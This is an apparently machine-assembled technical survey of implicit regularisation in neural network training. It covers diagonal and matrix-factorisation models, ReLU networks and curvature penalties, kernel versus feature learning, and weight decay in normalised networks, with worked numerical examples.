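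Zhao's example shows the transition on data with feature values 1 and 2 and label 1. The minimum-norm solution is (1/5, 2/5), and the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 1/2). The table gives the first coefficient for different initial weights. The three-layer model has βᵢ = uᵢ³ − vᵢ³.

| Initial weight α | Two layers, gradient flow | Two layers, exact fit closest to the initial weights | Three layers, gradient flow |
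|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.026 | 0.0053 |
| 0.01 | 0.0070 | 0.00034 | 0.0000074 |

A vanishing ridge penalty on the weights would give 0 in every row, because it ignores the starting point. The third column instead uses a vanishing penalty on the distance from the initial weights. This matches gradient flow in both limits but not between them. At α = 0.1, its first coefficient is less than half the one gradient flow reaches. Woodworth and colleagues showed that the distance penalty differs from the penalty that gradient flow implicitly minimises, and that it approaches the sum of absolute values much sooner as α shrinks. The two penalties coincide in ordinary linear regression, so the gap comes entirely from the layered weights.

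The small-α limit is also harder to reach. Training with a moderately large α closely approximates the minimum-norm solution, but a two-layer model can need an exponentially small α to approximate the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Unequal initial weights affect the solution only in the large-α limit, where a feature whose weights start twice as large as another's has a squared penalty on its coefficient that is a quarter as strong.

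Woodworth and colleagues tested the consequences on problems with independent normal features and few nonzero true coefficients. The solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values needs a number of examples proportional to the number of relevant features times the logarithm of the total number of features, while the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm needs a number proportional to the total. When there were barely enough examples for the first solution, gradient training had to start from extremely small weights to generalise. With slightly more examples, it could start from much larger weights.

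Small initial weights slow training because the gradient is zero when all the weights are zero, and it takes time to move away from that point. Woodworth and colleagues therefore suspect that practical networks work best just outside the lazy regime. They trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, multiplying its standard initial weights by different constants. Every network fitted the training data perfectly. The test error was about 1.4 per cent for multipliers up to 2 and about 2.4 per cent for multipliers of 50 or more, close to the 2.7 per cent they got by training only the output layer.

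### How depth changes the effect of small weights

In the table, the three-layer column falls much faster than the two-layer one. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, proved upper and lower bounds that explain the difference. Let a be the initial size of each term in a coefficient, which is α² for two layers and α³ for three. Let the error be the distance between the gradient-flow solution and the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. As a goes to zero, the error shrinks like

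- a^(1−ϱ) with two layers, and
- a with three or more layers.

The constant ϱ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the data. It is the most that the total of the coefficients used by the sparse solution can fall when a total of 1 is put on the unused features and all training predictions stay the same. In Zhao's example, adding 1 to the first coefficient allows the second to fall by 1/2, so ϱ = 1/2. The two-layer error then shrinks like (α²)^{1/2} = α, so weights ten times smaller give an error ten times smaller, as in the last two rows.

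Noise in the labels pushes ϱ towards 1. If ϱ is 0.9, making the error ten times smaller requires two-layer weights that start 100,000 times smaller. With three layers, starting weights about 2.2 times smaller are enough once the error follows its limiting rate. Matt and Stöger simulated 60 examples with 300 features, five of which had nonzero true coefficients. Once they added noise, the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values used many more than five features. At a noise level of 3 per cent, models with three or more layers recovered the true coefficients about as well as that fit did, from starting points of practical size. The two-layer model did not, even with a = 10⁻⁷.

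Changes to the training procedure can have the same effect as smaller initial weights. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, describe one such result for weight normalisation, which trains the direction and the length of the weight vector separately. If the length has a lower learning rate than the direction, the guarantee is the same as if the initial weights had been smaller by a computable factor. This factor is about 21 when the minimum-norm solution has length 1, the initial length is 0.5, and the learning rate for the length is a tenth of the rate for the direction.

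Depth therefore helps gradient training reach the smallest sum of absolute values, but it does not change the target. A ridge penalty on the weights behaves differently, because with D layers it becomes a penalty on Σ|βᵢ|^(2/D). Take two training examples with features (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4), both with label 1. Two exact fits compete:

| Solution | Sum of absolute values | Sum of the absolute values to the power 2/3 |
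|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 1.84 |

A three-layer diagonal network trained from very small weights learns coefficients close to (1, 1, 0). With a vanishing ridge penalty on the network's weights, the global minimum of the loss is at (0, 0, 2.5). On a new input (0, 0, 1), the first model predicts about 0 and the second predicts 2.5. Training with the penalty might not reach (0, 0, 2.5) either, because (1, 1, 0) is a local minimum of the penalised loss.

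The disagreement depends on the loss. Woodworth and colleagues note that with the logistic loss, where the starting point has no lasting influence, gradient training leads to the sum of absolute values at some depths but not others. This fits Lyu and Li's theorem on homogeneous networks.

### Completing a two-by-two matrix

With full weight matrices, gradient training can also change the singular vectors, which makes the analysis much harder. The usual test is matrix completion, in which a model is trained on some entries of a matrix and has to fill in the others. The model is a product of weight matrices, called a matrix factorisation.

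In 2017, Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues trained such models from small weights and found that they tended to produce matrices of low rank, even though the layers were wide enough to represent any rank. They conjectured that gradient descent with small steps and a start close to zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. If so, a vanishing ridge penalty on the weights of a two-layer model would give the same solution as training. In 2019, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues found that deeper factorisations recovered low-rank matrices more accurately. They conjectured instead that, for any norm and any depth of at least two, there is some set of known entries on which training fails to minimise that norm.

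Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, decided between the two views with a very small example. Three entries of a matrix are known and the fourth, x, is free:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The product of the two singular values is 1 for every x, and their sum, the nuclear norm, is √(x² + 4). The nuclear norm has its minimum of 2 at x = 0, where both singular values are 1. A vanishing ridge penalty on the weights also selects x = 0 for any number of layers L ≥ 2, because the product of the singular values is fixed and the sum of σ^(2/L) is therefore smallest when they are equal.

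At x = 10 the singular values are 10.1 and 0.1. As |x| grows, every norm of the matrix grows without limit, while the matrix gets closer to rank one. No exact fit has rank one, so the fits can only approach rank one as |x| goes to infinity. Keeping the norm low therefore conflicts with getting close to rank one.

Gradient flow goes to infinity if the product of the initial weight matrices has a positive determinant. Razin and Cohen assume that adjacent layers start balanced, with matching singular values, which holds approximately for small random weights. The argument is short:

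1. Under this assumption, the rate at which each singular value of the product changes contains a power of that singular value as a factor, with an exponent of at least 1. A singular value can shrink towards zero but cannot reach it in finite time.
2. The determinant therefore never becomes zero, so it stays positive throughout training.
3. Call the current entries w₁₁, w₁₂, w₂₁ and w₂₂. A positive determinant means that w₁₁w₂₂ is larger than w₁₂w₂₁.
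4. As the loss falls, w₁₂ and w₂₁ approach 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0. The free entry w₁₁ must then exceed roughly 1/|w₂₂| in size.

For example, if the three known entries are within 0.1 of their targets, the absolute value of w₁₁ is larger than 0.9²/0.1 = 8.1. If they are within 0.001, it is larger than 998.

A random start gives a positive determinant with probability one half, so the theorem does not cover half of the starting points. Reversing the sign of one row of a random matrix reverses the sign of its determinant, and both versions are equally likely if the entries have distributions symmetric about zero. Starting closer to zero does not help, because multiplying the initial weights by a small positive constant does not change the determinant's sign.

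The result describes what happens if the loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss does go to zero for two layers that start as multiples of the identity matrix. In their experiments, it also fell towards zero for other depths and starting weights. With small learning rates and small initial weights, the free entry grew as the loss fell. The effect was much stronger with three or more layers than with two, and in every run it eventually weakened.

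The example extends to values other than 1, 1 and 0. The two entries next to the free one can be any nonzero numbers z and z′, and the entry opposite it can be a small number ε. If the initial determinant has the same sign as zz′, which again has probability one half, the norm of the solution is at least of order |zz′|/|ε|. The free entry can be in any of the four positions, with a matching condition on the sign.

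A nonzero ε makes the case against the 2017 conjecture stronger, because the conjecture covers only training runs in which the matrix approaches a limit, so a diverging entry does not formally contradict it. With z = z′ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm has x = 0.01 and a nuclear norm of 2. A run that keeps its determinant positive and fits the data has to end at x = 100 or more, and at x = 100 the matrix has rank one.

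Razin and Cohen suggest that the implicit regularisation of matrix factorisation resembles minimising rank more than minimising a norm. In their experiments, gradient descent from small weights also tended to find low-rank solutions when factorising tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions. A tensor factorisation writes a tensor as a sum of products of vectors, and the tensor's rank is the smallest number of products needed. Tensor factorisation corresponds to a type of nonlinear network. Their proof concerns a problem designed to make rank and norm conflict, so the broader suggestion rests on these experiments.

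### Where the nuclear norm does describe training

Chou and colleagues set out the cases that theorists have settled. The nuclear-norm account has been proved for measurements that commute. Each measurement of a matrix W is the sum of the products of matching entries of W and a fixed matrix A, and the measurements commute if any two of these matrices A give the same product in either order. The eigenvectors of the model then stay fixed during training, and the problem reduces to a diagonal network. If all layers start as the same small multiple of the identity and gradient flow converges to an exact fit, that fit has the smallest nuclear norm among the exact fits with no negative eigenvalues.

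The condition is restrictive. At most 20 independent measurements of a 20 × 20 matrix can commute, but even a rank-one matrix of that size has 39 degrees of freedom, so 20 measurements cannot determine it. The measurements in Razin and Cohen's example do not commute.

For two layers, theorists have also proved that gradient descent recovers a low-rank matrix from more general measurements if it starts from small random weights and stops after a suitable number of steps. The measurements must approximately preserve the norm of low-rank matrices. Random normal measurements do this if their number is at least a constant times κ⁶r²d, where d is the size of the matrix, r its rank and κ the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value. Nobody has extended the result to three or more layers.

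Experiments on low-rank matrices often agree with the nuclear-norm account. Woodworth and colleagues completed 10 × 10 matrices of rank one from 60 random entries, using a two-layer network with k hidden units and random initial weights of standard deviation α. When α²k was well below 1, the solution's nuclear norm was almost equal to that of the true matrix. When α²k was well above 1, the estimates of the unknown entries hardly changed from their initial values, as in lazy training.

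Whether the model trains lazily depends on α²k, because training depends on the size of the layers as well as the size of their product. The initial entries of the product are only about α²√k. With a million hidden units and α² = 0.00001, these entries are about 0.01 but α²k is 10, so the model trains lazily even though its initial output is close to zero.

These experiments cannot separate the two conjectures, because with enough known entries the true matrix has both the lowest rank and the smallest nuclear norm. Experiments with fewer measurements are more informative. Chou and colleagues show success rates for 20 × 20 matrices of rank 2, which have 76 degrees of freedom. Gradient descent recovered them from close to 76 random measurements with three or four layers, but needed considerably more with two. This difference would not appear if training minimised the same norm at every depth.

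### Low rank through early stopping

Low rank can also appear during training and disappear later. Suppose that the whole target matrix is known, so there is only one exact fit and the solution depends on when training stops. For two layers that start at α times the identity, gradient flow on half the squared error fits each positive eigenvalue s of a symmetric target separately. After time t, the model's eigenvalue is

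s / (1 + (s/α² − 1)e^(−2st)).

The model reaches half of an eigenvalue s at time ln(s/α² − 1)/(2s), so it fits large eigenvalues first. With α = 0.01, it reaches half of an eigenvalue of 1 at t = 4.6 and half of an eigenvalue of 0.1 at t = 34.5. At any time, a single-layer model that starts at zero has fitted the same fraction of both eigenvalues.

The table compares early stopping with ridge penalties for a target with these two eigenvalues. Each penalty is 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights, added to half the squared error. With two layers, the penalty reduces each singular value by 0.1 and sets those below 0.1 to zero.

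| Method | Eigenvalue 1 | Eigenvalue 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge penalty on the matrix itself | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| Ridge penalty on the weights of two layers | 0.900 | 0 |
| Two layers without a penalty, stopped at t = 15 | 1.000 | 0.002 |

The penalty on the layered weights removes the small eigenvalue but also shrinks the large one. Early stopping almost removes the small eigenvalue and leaves the large one intact. Similarly, in linear regression, early stopping fits the strong directions more completely than ridge does. Chou and colleagues report that deeper networks fit different eigenvalues at more widely separated times during training.

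Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved that this low-rank phase persists under small errors in the target. The phase begins when the model has fitted the leading eigenvalues and ends when it starts to fit the next one, so the gap between them has to be large enough. They bound how much an error in the target shifts both times. If an error raises the small eigenvalue in the example from 0.1 to 0.12, the model has still reached only 0.004 of it at t = 15. Their theorem assumes that the whole matrix is known, up to the error, so it does not apply to completion problems like Razin and Cohen's.

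Balzano and colleagues found signs of the same bias in nonlinear networks. In a multilayer network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, training changed only a small share of the singular values of the second-to-last weight matrix. They also describe how to use this bias in fine-tuning. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, keeps the pretrained weight matrices fixed and adds to each a trainable product of two thin matrices, while a variant called Deep LoRA uses three. On a sentence-similarity task with the language model BERT and a maximum rank of 8, LoRA's updates reached the maximum rank in every layer, while Deep LoRA's had lower ranks and were zero in most layers. Deep LoRA also had lower test loss when training data were scarce.

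This agrees with the stronger low-rank bias of three-layer linear networks. However, Deep LoRA also uses a special initialisation and different learning rates for its factors, so depth may not be the only cause. Balzano and colleagues add that the best weights of a nonlinear network are often not low-rank, even when the updates are, and that almost all of the theory still concerns linear networks.

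## ReLU networks that learn features

In linear networks, a squared penalty on several layers of weights favours sparse or low-rank solutions, but the function stays linear. A ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces, and each hidden unit can add one bend. With a single input, one can plot the function and see where gradient training and a ridge penalty place the bends.

### Four points, four curves

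Take the training points (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1). The curvature of a function f is its second derivative f″, the rate at which its slope changes. The total absolute curvature ∫|f″| adds up all changes of slope, so a kink contributes only the size of its jump. The total squared curvature ∫(f″)² is infinite for any function with a kink. These functions all pass through the four points:

| Function | Value at x = 1.5 | Total absolute curvature | Total squared curvature |
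|---|---|---|---|
| Natural cubic spline | −0.15 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Straight lines, with kinks at 1 and 2 | 0 | 2 | infinite |
| V shape, with one kink at 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | infinite |
| Parabola between 1 and 2, straight elsewhere | −0.25 | 2 | 4 |

The natural cubic spline has the smallest squared curvature of all functions through these points. Jin and Montúfar (2020) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* that lazy training of a very wide network leads to this type of curve. For a network with one input and one hidden layer of m ReLU units, trained with squared loss, they showed that training finds the exact fit whose difference from the initial function has the smallest weighted squared curvature, up to an error of order 1/√m. The result requires first subtracting a suitable straight line from the labels.

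The square comes from the way many units share the work:

1. The output weights start at a size of about 1/√m, so the gradients for the incoming weights are small and training mostly changes the output weights.
2. Suppose that k units have their kinks near the point x. To give the function a curvature c there, the changes in their output weights must add up to about c.
3. The sum of squared changes is smallest if each unit changes by c/k, which costs c²/k.

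The minimum-norm solution therefore penalises squared curvature, more heavily where few units have their kinks. If the initial weights and biases are normal with variance 1, the penalty is proportional to (1 + x²)², so the same curvature is penalised 25 times as heavily at x = 2 as at x = 0. Suitable uniform initial weights make the penalty the same everywhere, and the solution is then the natural cubic spline. Stopping training early gives approximately a smoothing spline, which minimises the squared errors plus a multiple of the squared curvature. This multiple is inversely proportional to the training time. So the ridge model works well for lazy networks, and its penalty has a clear meaning in terms of the function.

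### Why weight decay penalises absolute curvature

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, allowed a network to choose its features freely. They asked for the smallest sum of squared weights with which a one-input ReLU network of any width can represent a given function. The derivation starts from the fact that a squared penalty on both layers acts like a penalty on Σ|v|, where v is a unit's outgoing weight and its incoming weight is +1 or −1:

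1. A unit with its kink at b outputs either v·max(0, x − b) or v·max(0, b − x). In both cases the slope of the function rises by v at b.
2. The curvature of f at a point is therefore the total outgoing weight of the units with kinks there. Producing it requires Σ|v| to be at least ∫|f″|.
3. The right-facing and left-facing units at the same kink differ only by a straight line, so the division of weight between them sets the overall tilt of f. The slopes of f at the far left and the far right add up to the total weight of the right-facing units minus that of the left-facing ones. Σ|v| must be at least the absolute value of this sum too.

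The smallest possible value of half the sum of squared weights is the larger of the two bounds:

max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| ).

The second term matters for functions with little curvature. A straight line of slope 1 has none, but it still costs 2.

In the four-point example the cost is 2 for every function except the cubic spline. Two hidden units are enough for the straight-line fit, max(0, 1 − x) + max(0, x − 2), and for the V shape, max(0, 1.5 − x) + max(0, x − 1.5) − 0.5. All incoming and outgoing weights have size 1 in both networks, so a ridge penalty on the weights is the same for both. The penalty allows any prediction between −0.5 and 0 at x = 1.5, whereas lazy training gives a single prediction for a given initial function.

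Savarese and colleagues saw this ambiguity in trained networks. They fitted ten points with a very small penalty, using two networks with 20 and 100 hidden units. Both reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but computed different functions. Joining the points with straight lines is always a solution if the two end slopes are right. The theory also applies to finite networks, because some minimiser needs at most one more unit than there are data points. The theory leaves the biases unpenalised, and penalising them would change the results substantially.

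With several inputs, a ReLU unit bends the function along a hyperplane instead of at a point. Ongie and Soudry (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, found the corresponding penalty. To compute it, they apply a high-order derivative to the function, integrate the result over every hyperplane and add up the absolute values of the integrals. Jin and Montúfar's result for lazy training has the same form with squares in place of absolute values, so the contrast also holds with several inputs.

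Training without weight decay can also penalise absolute curvature. Vardi reports that stochastic gradient descent with large steps on one-input ReLU networks favours functions with a bounded weighted total of |f″|, because it cannot settle at sharp minima of the loss. For infinitely wide two-layer networks trained on the logistic loss, gradient flow maximises the margin relative to a function norm derived from the sum of |v|. Both results are for settings outside the lazy regime, the first with large steps and the second with classification. The case for such a penalty is much weaker for gradient flow on the squared loss.

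### One ReLU unit has no exact penalty

A penalty R, which is a function of the weights, describes implicit regularisation if gradient flow always ends at the exact fit with the smallest R. In linear regression started at zero, R is the norm. The norm also works for a single unit with a strictly increasing activation function, because each label then fixes the value of w·x. Vardi and Shamir (2020) proved in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* that for a single ReLU unit, with output max(0, w·x), any such R must be constant over all nonzero weights.

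Their example has three training inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with labels 16, 18 and 0. The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three for every s ≤ 0, since the unit outputs zero whenever the third score, γ(s − 1), is negative. The smallest-norm fit is (5, −1, 0). Gradient flow from zero takes a detour if γ is positive:

1. The first two examples initially push the second weight up, which gives the third input a positive score although its label is 0.
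2. The third example then pushes the second and third weights down.
3. As the second weight heads for −1, the third score turns negative. The example stops contributing a gradient, and the third weight stays at the negative value it has reached.

This value is exactly 0 for γ = 0, and about −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

Every (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fits each of these datasets, but training reaches a different one on each. A valid R must be minimised over this set at every point that training reaches, so it has the same value at all of them. Rotating the inputs rotates the whole training path, and scaling the labels scales it. R therefore keeps its value when any weight vector is changed by adding a perpendicular vector whose length is a certain fraction of the weight vector's. Such steps connect all vectors of the same length, so R can depend only on length. Each step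 also makes the vector slightly longer without changing R. Since R cannot fall as the length grows, it is the same at every length.

The theorem rules out an exact formula, but a ridge model could still be a good approximation for a single unit. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so a gradient step that corrects an error on an example never moves w away from a weight vector w* that fits the data exactly. If training starts from zero, w stays within a distance ‖w*‖ of w*, so its final norm is at most 2‖w*‖. Taking w* to be the smallest-norm exact fit, the final weights are at most twice as long as that fit. In the example with γ = 5, they are less than 0.1 per cent longer.

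Vardi and Shamir also studied one hidden unit with a trainable output weight, v·max(0, w·x). Gradient flow keeps ‖w‖² − v² constant, so if training starts near zero, |v| stays close to ‖w‖. A ridge penalty on the weights selects the same balance. Vardi and Shamir argue that this balance is the only property that a function of the weights can express here, and that any general rule for two-layer ReLU networks, such as a preference for small norms or sparsity, would have to hold in this case. Part of their argument relies on simulations, where the third weight stayed negative as they shrank the starting point from 1 to 10⁻⁵.

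The difficulty comes from the ReLU's zero slope for negative inputs. Vardi notes that researchers have found an explicit regulariser R for one hidden unit with a leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope there.

### Orthogonal inputs

The ridge description can still hold when the data are restricted. Vardi reports that Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion proved in 2022 that, if the training inputs are orthogonal, gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network with suitable initial weights converges to an exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. A ridge penalty selects the same minimum as its strength goes to zero.

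When the inputs have length one, this solution can be built from two hidden units. One fits all the positive labels, with input weights that point along the sum of their inputs, each multiplied by its label. It outputs zero on the other inputs because they are at right angles to these weights. The second unit fits the negative labels in the same way. Half the sum of squared weights is then the square root of the sum of the squared positive labels, plus the same quantity for the negative labels. For four examples labelled 1, this is 2 with one shared unit and 4 with four separate units.

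Requiring orthogonal inputs is restrictive, because the number of orthogonal inputs cannot exceed the input dimension, and natural images are far from orthogonal. According to Simon and colleagues, no common framework yet connects the solvable models that are non-linear in both the inputs and the weights.

### A task for weight decay that no kernel ridge can match

A ridge penalty on a network's weights can require a very different amount of data from a ridge penalty on its tangent kernel. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a classification task. The first two of the d input coordinates determine the label. They are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) for label +1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) for label −1, with all four pairs equally likely. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs.

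The label equals |x₁| − |x₂|. Four ReLU units can compute it with a sum of squared weights of 8, for any number of noise coordinates. With n training examples, the network that minimises the logistic loss plus a very small ridge penalty on the weights has an error rate of at most order √(d/n). Widening the network cannot lower the largest achievable margin, so this bound still holds with extra units.

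The kernel's features are fixed and spread over all the coordinates, so a predictor that relies mainly on the first two needs a very large kernel norm. With up to d² examples, every weighted sum of kernel similarities to the training inputs has an error rate above some positive constant. This includes kernel ridge regression with any penalty and kernel regression with early stopping. Ignoring constants, for d = 1,000 and a million examples, the bound on the network's error rate is about 3 per cent, while the kernel method has still not learned the task.

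The network's guarantee applies to the global minimum of the penalised loss, which ordinary training may miss. Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches this minimum in polynomial time if the network is infinitely wide. The method in effect re-initialises a tiny fraction of the units at every step.

They also trained finite networks from large initial weights on 200 examples with 20 inputs, labelled by a network with ten hidden units. Without a penalty, few units switched between active and inactive on the training examples, as in lazy training. With a penalty of 0.0005, the weights moved further, the margin grew and test accuracy was higher. Both runs began from the same weights and could fit the data, so the penalty caused the difference.

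### When a kernel keeps up

Kernel regression learns polynomials in order of degree. Montanari (2025) gives the theorem in *Overparametrized models* for inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere in d dimensions. If the sample size n lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), a kernel that depends only on the inner product of two inputs learns the part of the target of degree up to ℓ and essentially nothing of higher degree. The tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth are of this type. To leading order, no ridge penalty improves on λ = 0.

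If the target is a single ReLU unit, the linear part accounts for about 73 per cent of its variance and the quadratic part for most of the rest. A kernel therefore leaves about 27 per cent unlearned until n exceeds d², or a million examples when d = 1,000. For a smooth, strictly increasing activation, a network with one hidden unit learns a target that is a single unit of that kind from about d log d examples, or roughly 7,000 for the same d. A very wide lazy network fits the same training data perfectly but generalises like the kernel, so adding units here makes the predictions worse.

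The comparison also depends on width. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues analysed networks with quadratic activations learning a quadratic function in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (2019). A fully trained network can beat its linearised version by an unlimited margin when it has fewer units than input dimensions, but both reach zero error when it has more.

Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and this helps kernels. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, let the target depend on d₀ of the d input directions and gave those directions r² times the variance of the others. The number that matters for a kernel is then the effective dimension, the larger of d₀ and d/r². Learning a polynomial of degree ℓ takes about that number to the power ℓ. With d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, the examples needed are roughly:

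| Relative variance r² | Effective dimension | Degree 2 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 | 270 million |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 66,000 |

In the last row the kernel does as well as if it had been given the 16 relevant directions. The network's approximation guarantee does not depend on r. But the guarantee does not cover training, and in simulations the network's test error also rose as r fell, though more slowly than the kernel's.

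The researchers tested this account on images, where most of the variation and most of the information about the label lie in low spatial frequencies. On unaltered Fashion-MNIST, two-layer networks, their linearised versions and the corresponding kernels had similar accuracy. Adding noise to the high frequencies spreads the variance of the inputs more evenly, and it lowered the kernels' accuracy much faster than the network's. The same happened on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they replaced the low frequencies with matching noise, which forced the models to use directions of small variance. Kernels can also be more accurate than networks, as the fully connected kernel was in Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison.

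### Measured learning curves

Similar accuracy at one dataset size can hide a difference in how fast the error falls. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured whole learning curves. They trained a small convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10, and trained its kernels with the same optimiser, the same squared loss and the best stopping time. The error fell approximately like n^(−β):

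| Model | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel of the finite network at its initial weights | 0.185 | 42-fold |
| Tangent kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26-fold |
| Network | 0.307 | 9.6-fold |

The network's exponent stayed between 0.26 and 0.34 when Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran changed the width or learning rate, used full-batch training, removed momentum or trained to convergence. The infinite kernel's exponent stayed near 0.21. With 4,000 images, widening the network first improved its accuracy and then reduced it towards that of the infinite kernel. The decline was stronger on a second task, deciding whether a house number's digit is odd or even, at widths up to 4,096. Both tasks are binary, and the researchers do not claim that the gap appears on every dataset.

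They also extracted the tangent kernel during training and refitted it to the data. For about 140 batches the kernel hardly changed and the network behaved like its linearised version. After that, the error of the extracted kernel fell steadily on a logarithmic scale. It did not stabilise early, as previous work had reported.

A kernel taken from the end of training on n images and refitted to those images was almost as accurate as the network. But when Vyas and colleagues froze the kernels learned from 16,000 and 64,000 images and fitted them to datasets of different sizes, the error fell as a power of dataset size with an exponent of only about 0.10, so halving it would take roughly a thousand times more data. Kernel regression on the learned features can therefore reproduce a trained network's accuracy on one dataset, but it cannot predict the accuracy after training on a larger one, where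 the network would learn better features.

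## Normalised networks and language models: what weight decay does

In the ReLU networks discussed so far, shrinking the weights shrinks the output, so a ridge penalty on the weights limits the functions that training can reach. Most current networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, so many of the weights can shrink without changing the output. Weight decay still improves such networks, mainly by changing how much each training step changes the weights' direction.

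### Scale invariance

A hidden unit computes a score w·x from its incoming weights w and passes it through a nonlinear function. Normalisation adjusts the score first:

- Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of the unit's scores over the current batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation.
- Layer normalisation does the same over all units of a layer, for a single input. RMSNorm, common in language models, only divides by the root mean square.
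- Weight normalisation divides the score by ‖w‖.

Learned parameters, usually a gain and a shift, then reset the scale. Multiplying the weights by a positive constant c multiplies the score and the divisor by c, so the output stays the same. (Layer normalisation and RMSNorm require the same c for the whole layer.) The training loss is then scale invariant, meaning that L(cw) = L(w) for every c > 0. Two facts follow:

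1. Differentiating both sides with respect to c at c = 1 gives w·∇L(w) = 0. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights.
2. Differentiating with respect to w gives ∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c. Doubling the weights halves the gradient.

A ridge penalty cannot select a function here, as van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*. Halving w leaves L(w) unchanged and cuts λ‖w‖² to a quarter, for any function and any λ. Shrinking the weights therefore always lowers the penalised loss, which has no minimum. This invariance to scale is one reason norm-based measures of trained networks are unstable.

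### The effective learning rate

A step of SGD with learning rate η moves the weights by η‖∇L(w)‖, at right angles to w. If g is the size of the gradient at w/‖w‖, then ‖∇L(w)‖ = g/‖w‖, so the size of the step relative to ‖w‖ is ηg/‖w‖². The factor η/‖w‖² is the effective learning rate of SGD. The size of Adam's steps depends little on the size of the gradient, so Adam's effective learning rate is η/‖w‖.

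The table shows how far one step turns the weights when η = 0.1 and g = 1. The last column is for an optimiser whose steps always have length 0.1, a simplified version of Adam.

| Norm of the weights | Size of the gradient | Turn with SGD | Turn with fixed-length steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.7° | 5.7° |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.4° | 2.9° |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.06° | 0.6° |

Without weight decay, every perpendicular step makes the weights longer, so training slows down even at a constant learning rate. Weight decay multiplies w by 1 − ηλ at each step. This leaves the direction and the output alone but makes later steps turn the weights further. The two effects eventually balance. An SGD step adds η²g²/‖w‖² to the squared norm and decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖², so the norm settles where ‖w‖⁴ = ηg²/(2λ). The relative size of a step is then

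√(2ηλ).

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step turns the weights by about 0.01 radians, or 0.57°. Quadrupling either η or λ doubles the angle, so in a scale-invariant layer λ is in effect a second learning rate. Van Laarhoven's paper prints the equilibrium rate as √(η/λ), but the weight norm it derives gives √(ηλ). *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) gives the same dependence on ηλ for AdamW, the version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step.

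Van Laarhoven tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network that used batch normalisation. The best learning rate for SGD was inversely proportional to λ, as expected if only their product matters. When he reset the weights to length one after every step, changing λ made almost no difference to the test error unless λ was large.

### Image networks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, found that weight decay raised the CIFAR-100 accuracy of a batch-normalised ResNet32 trained with SGD from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Almost all of the gain came from applying it to the normalised layers, where it cannot restrict the functions the network can represent. Applying it only to the final layer, which had no normalisation, made little difference.

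They then trained the network without weight decay but rescaled each layer after every epoch to the norm it had in the run with weight decay. Rescaling does not change the network's predictions, only its effective learning rate. It closed almost all of the accuracy gap between the two runs, and weight decay on the final layer closed the rest. In the ImageNet experiments of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, weight decay alone raised the accuracy of an Inception network by seven points. Inception uses batch normalisation, so the rescaling result suggests that some of that gain may have come from a larger effective learning rate.

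The effect is specific to normalised networks in at least one other setting. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, averaged the weights of pairs of trained networks. In normalised networks, stronger weight decay during training increased the averaged network's accuracy gain over the originals. A multilayer network without normalisation showed no trend.

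D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested the ridge model directly in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with the same λ but different initial learning rates, and later lowered the rate to 0.001 in every run. The runs ended with the same training loss and the same weight norm, so the ridge objective has the same value for all of them. Their test errors differed, however, and only runs with a large initial learning rate reached the lowest error.

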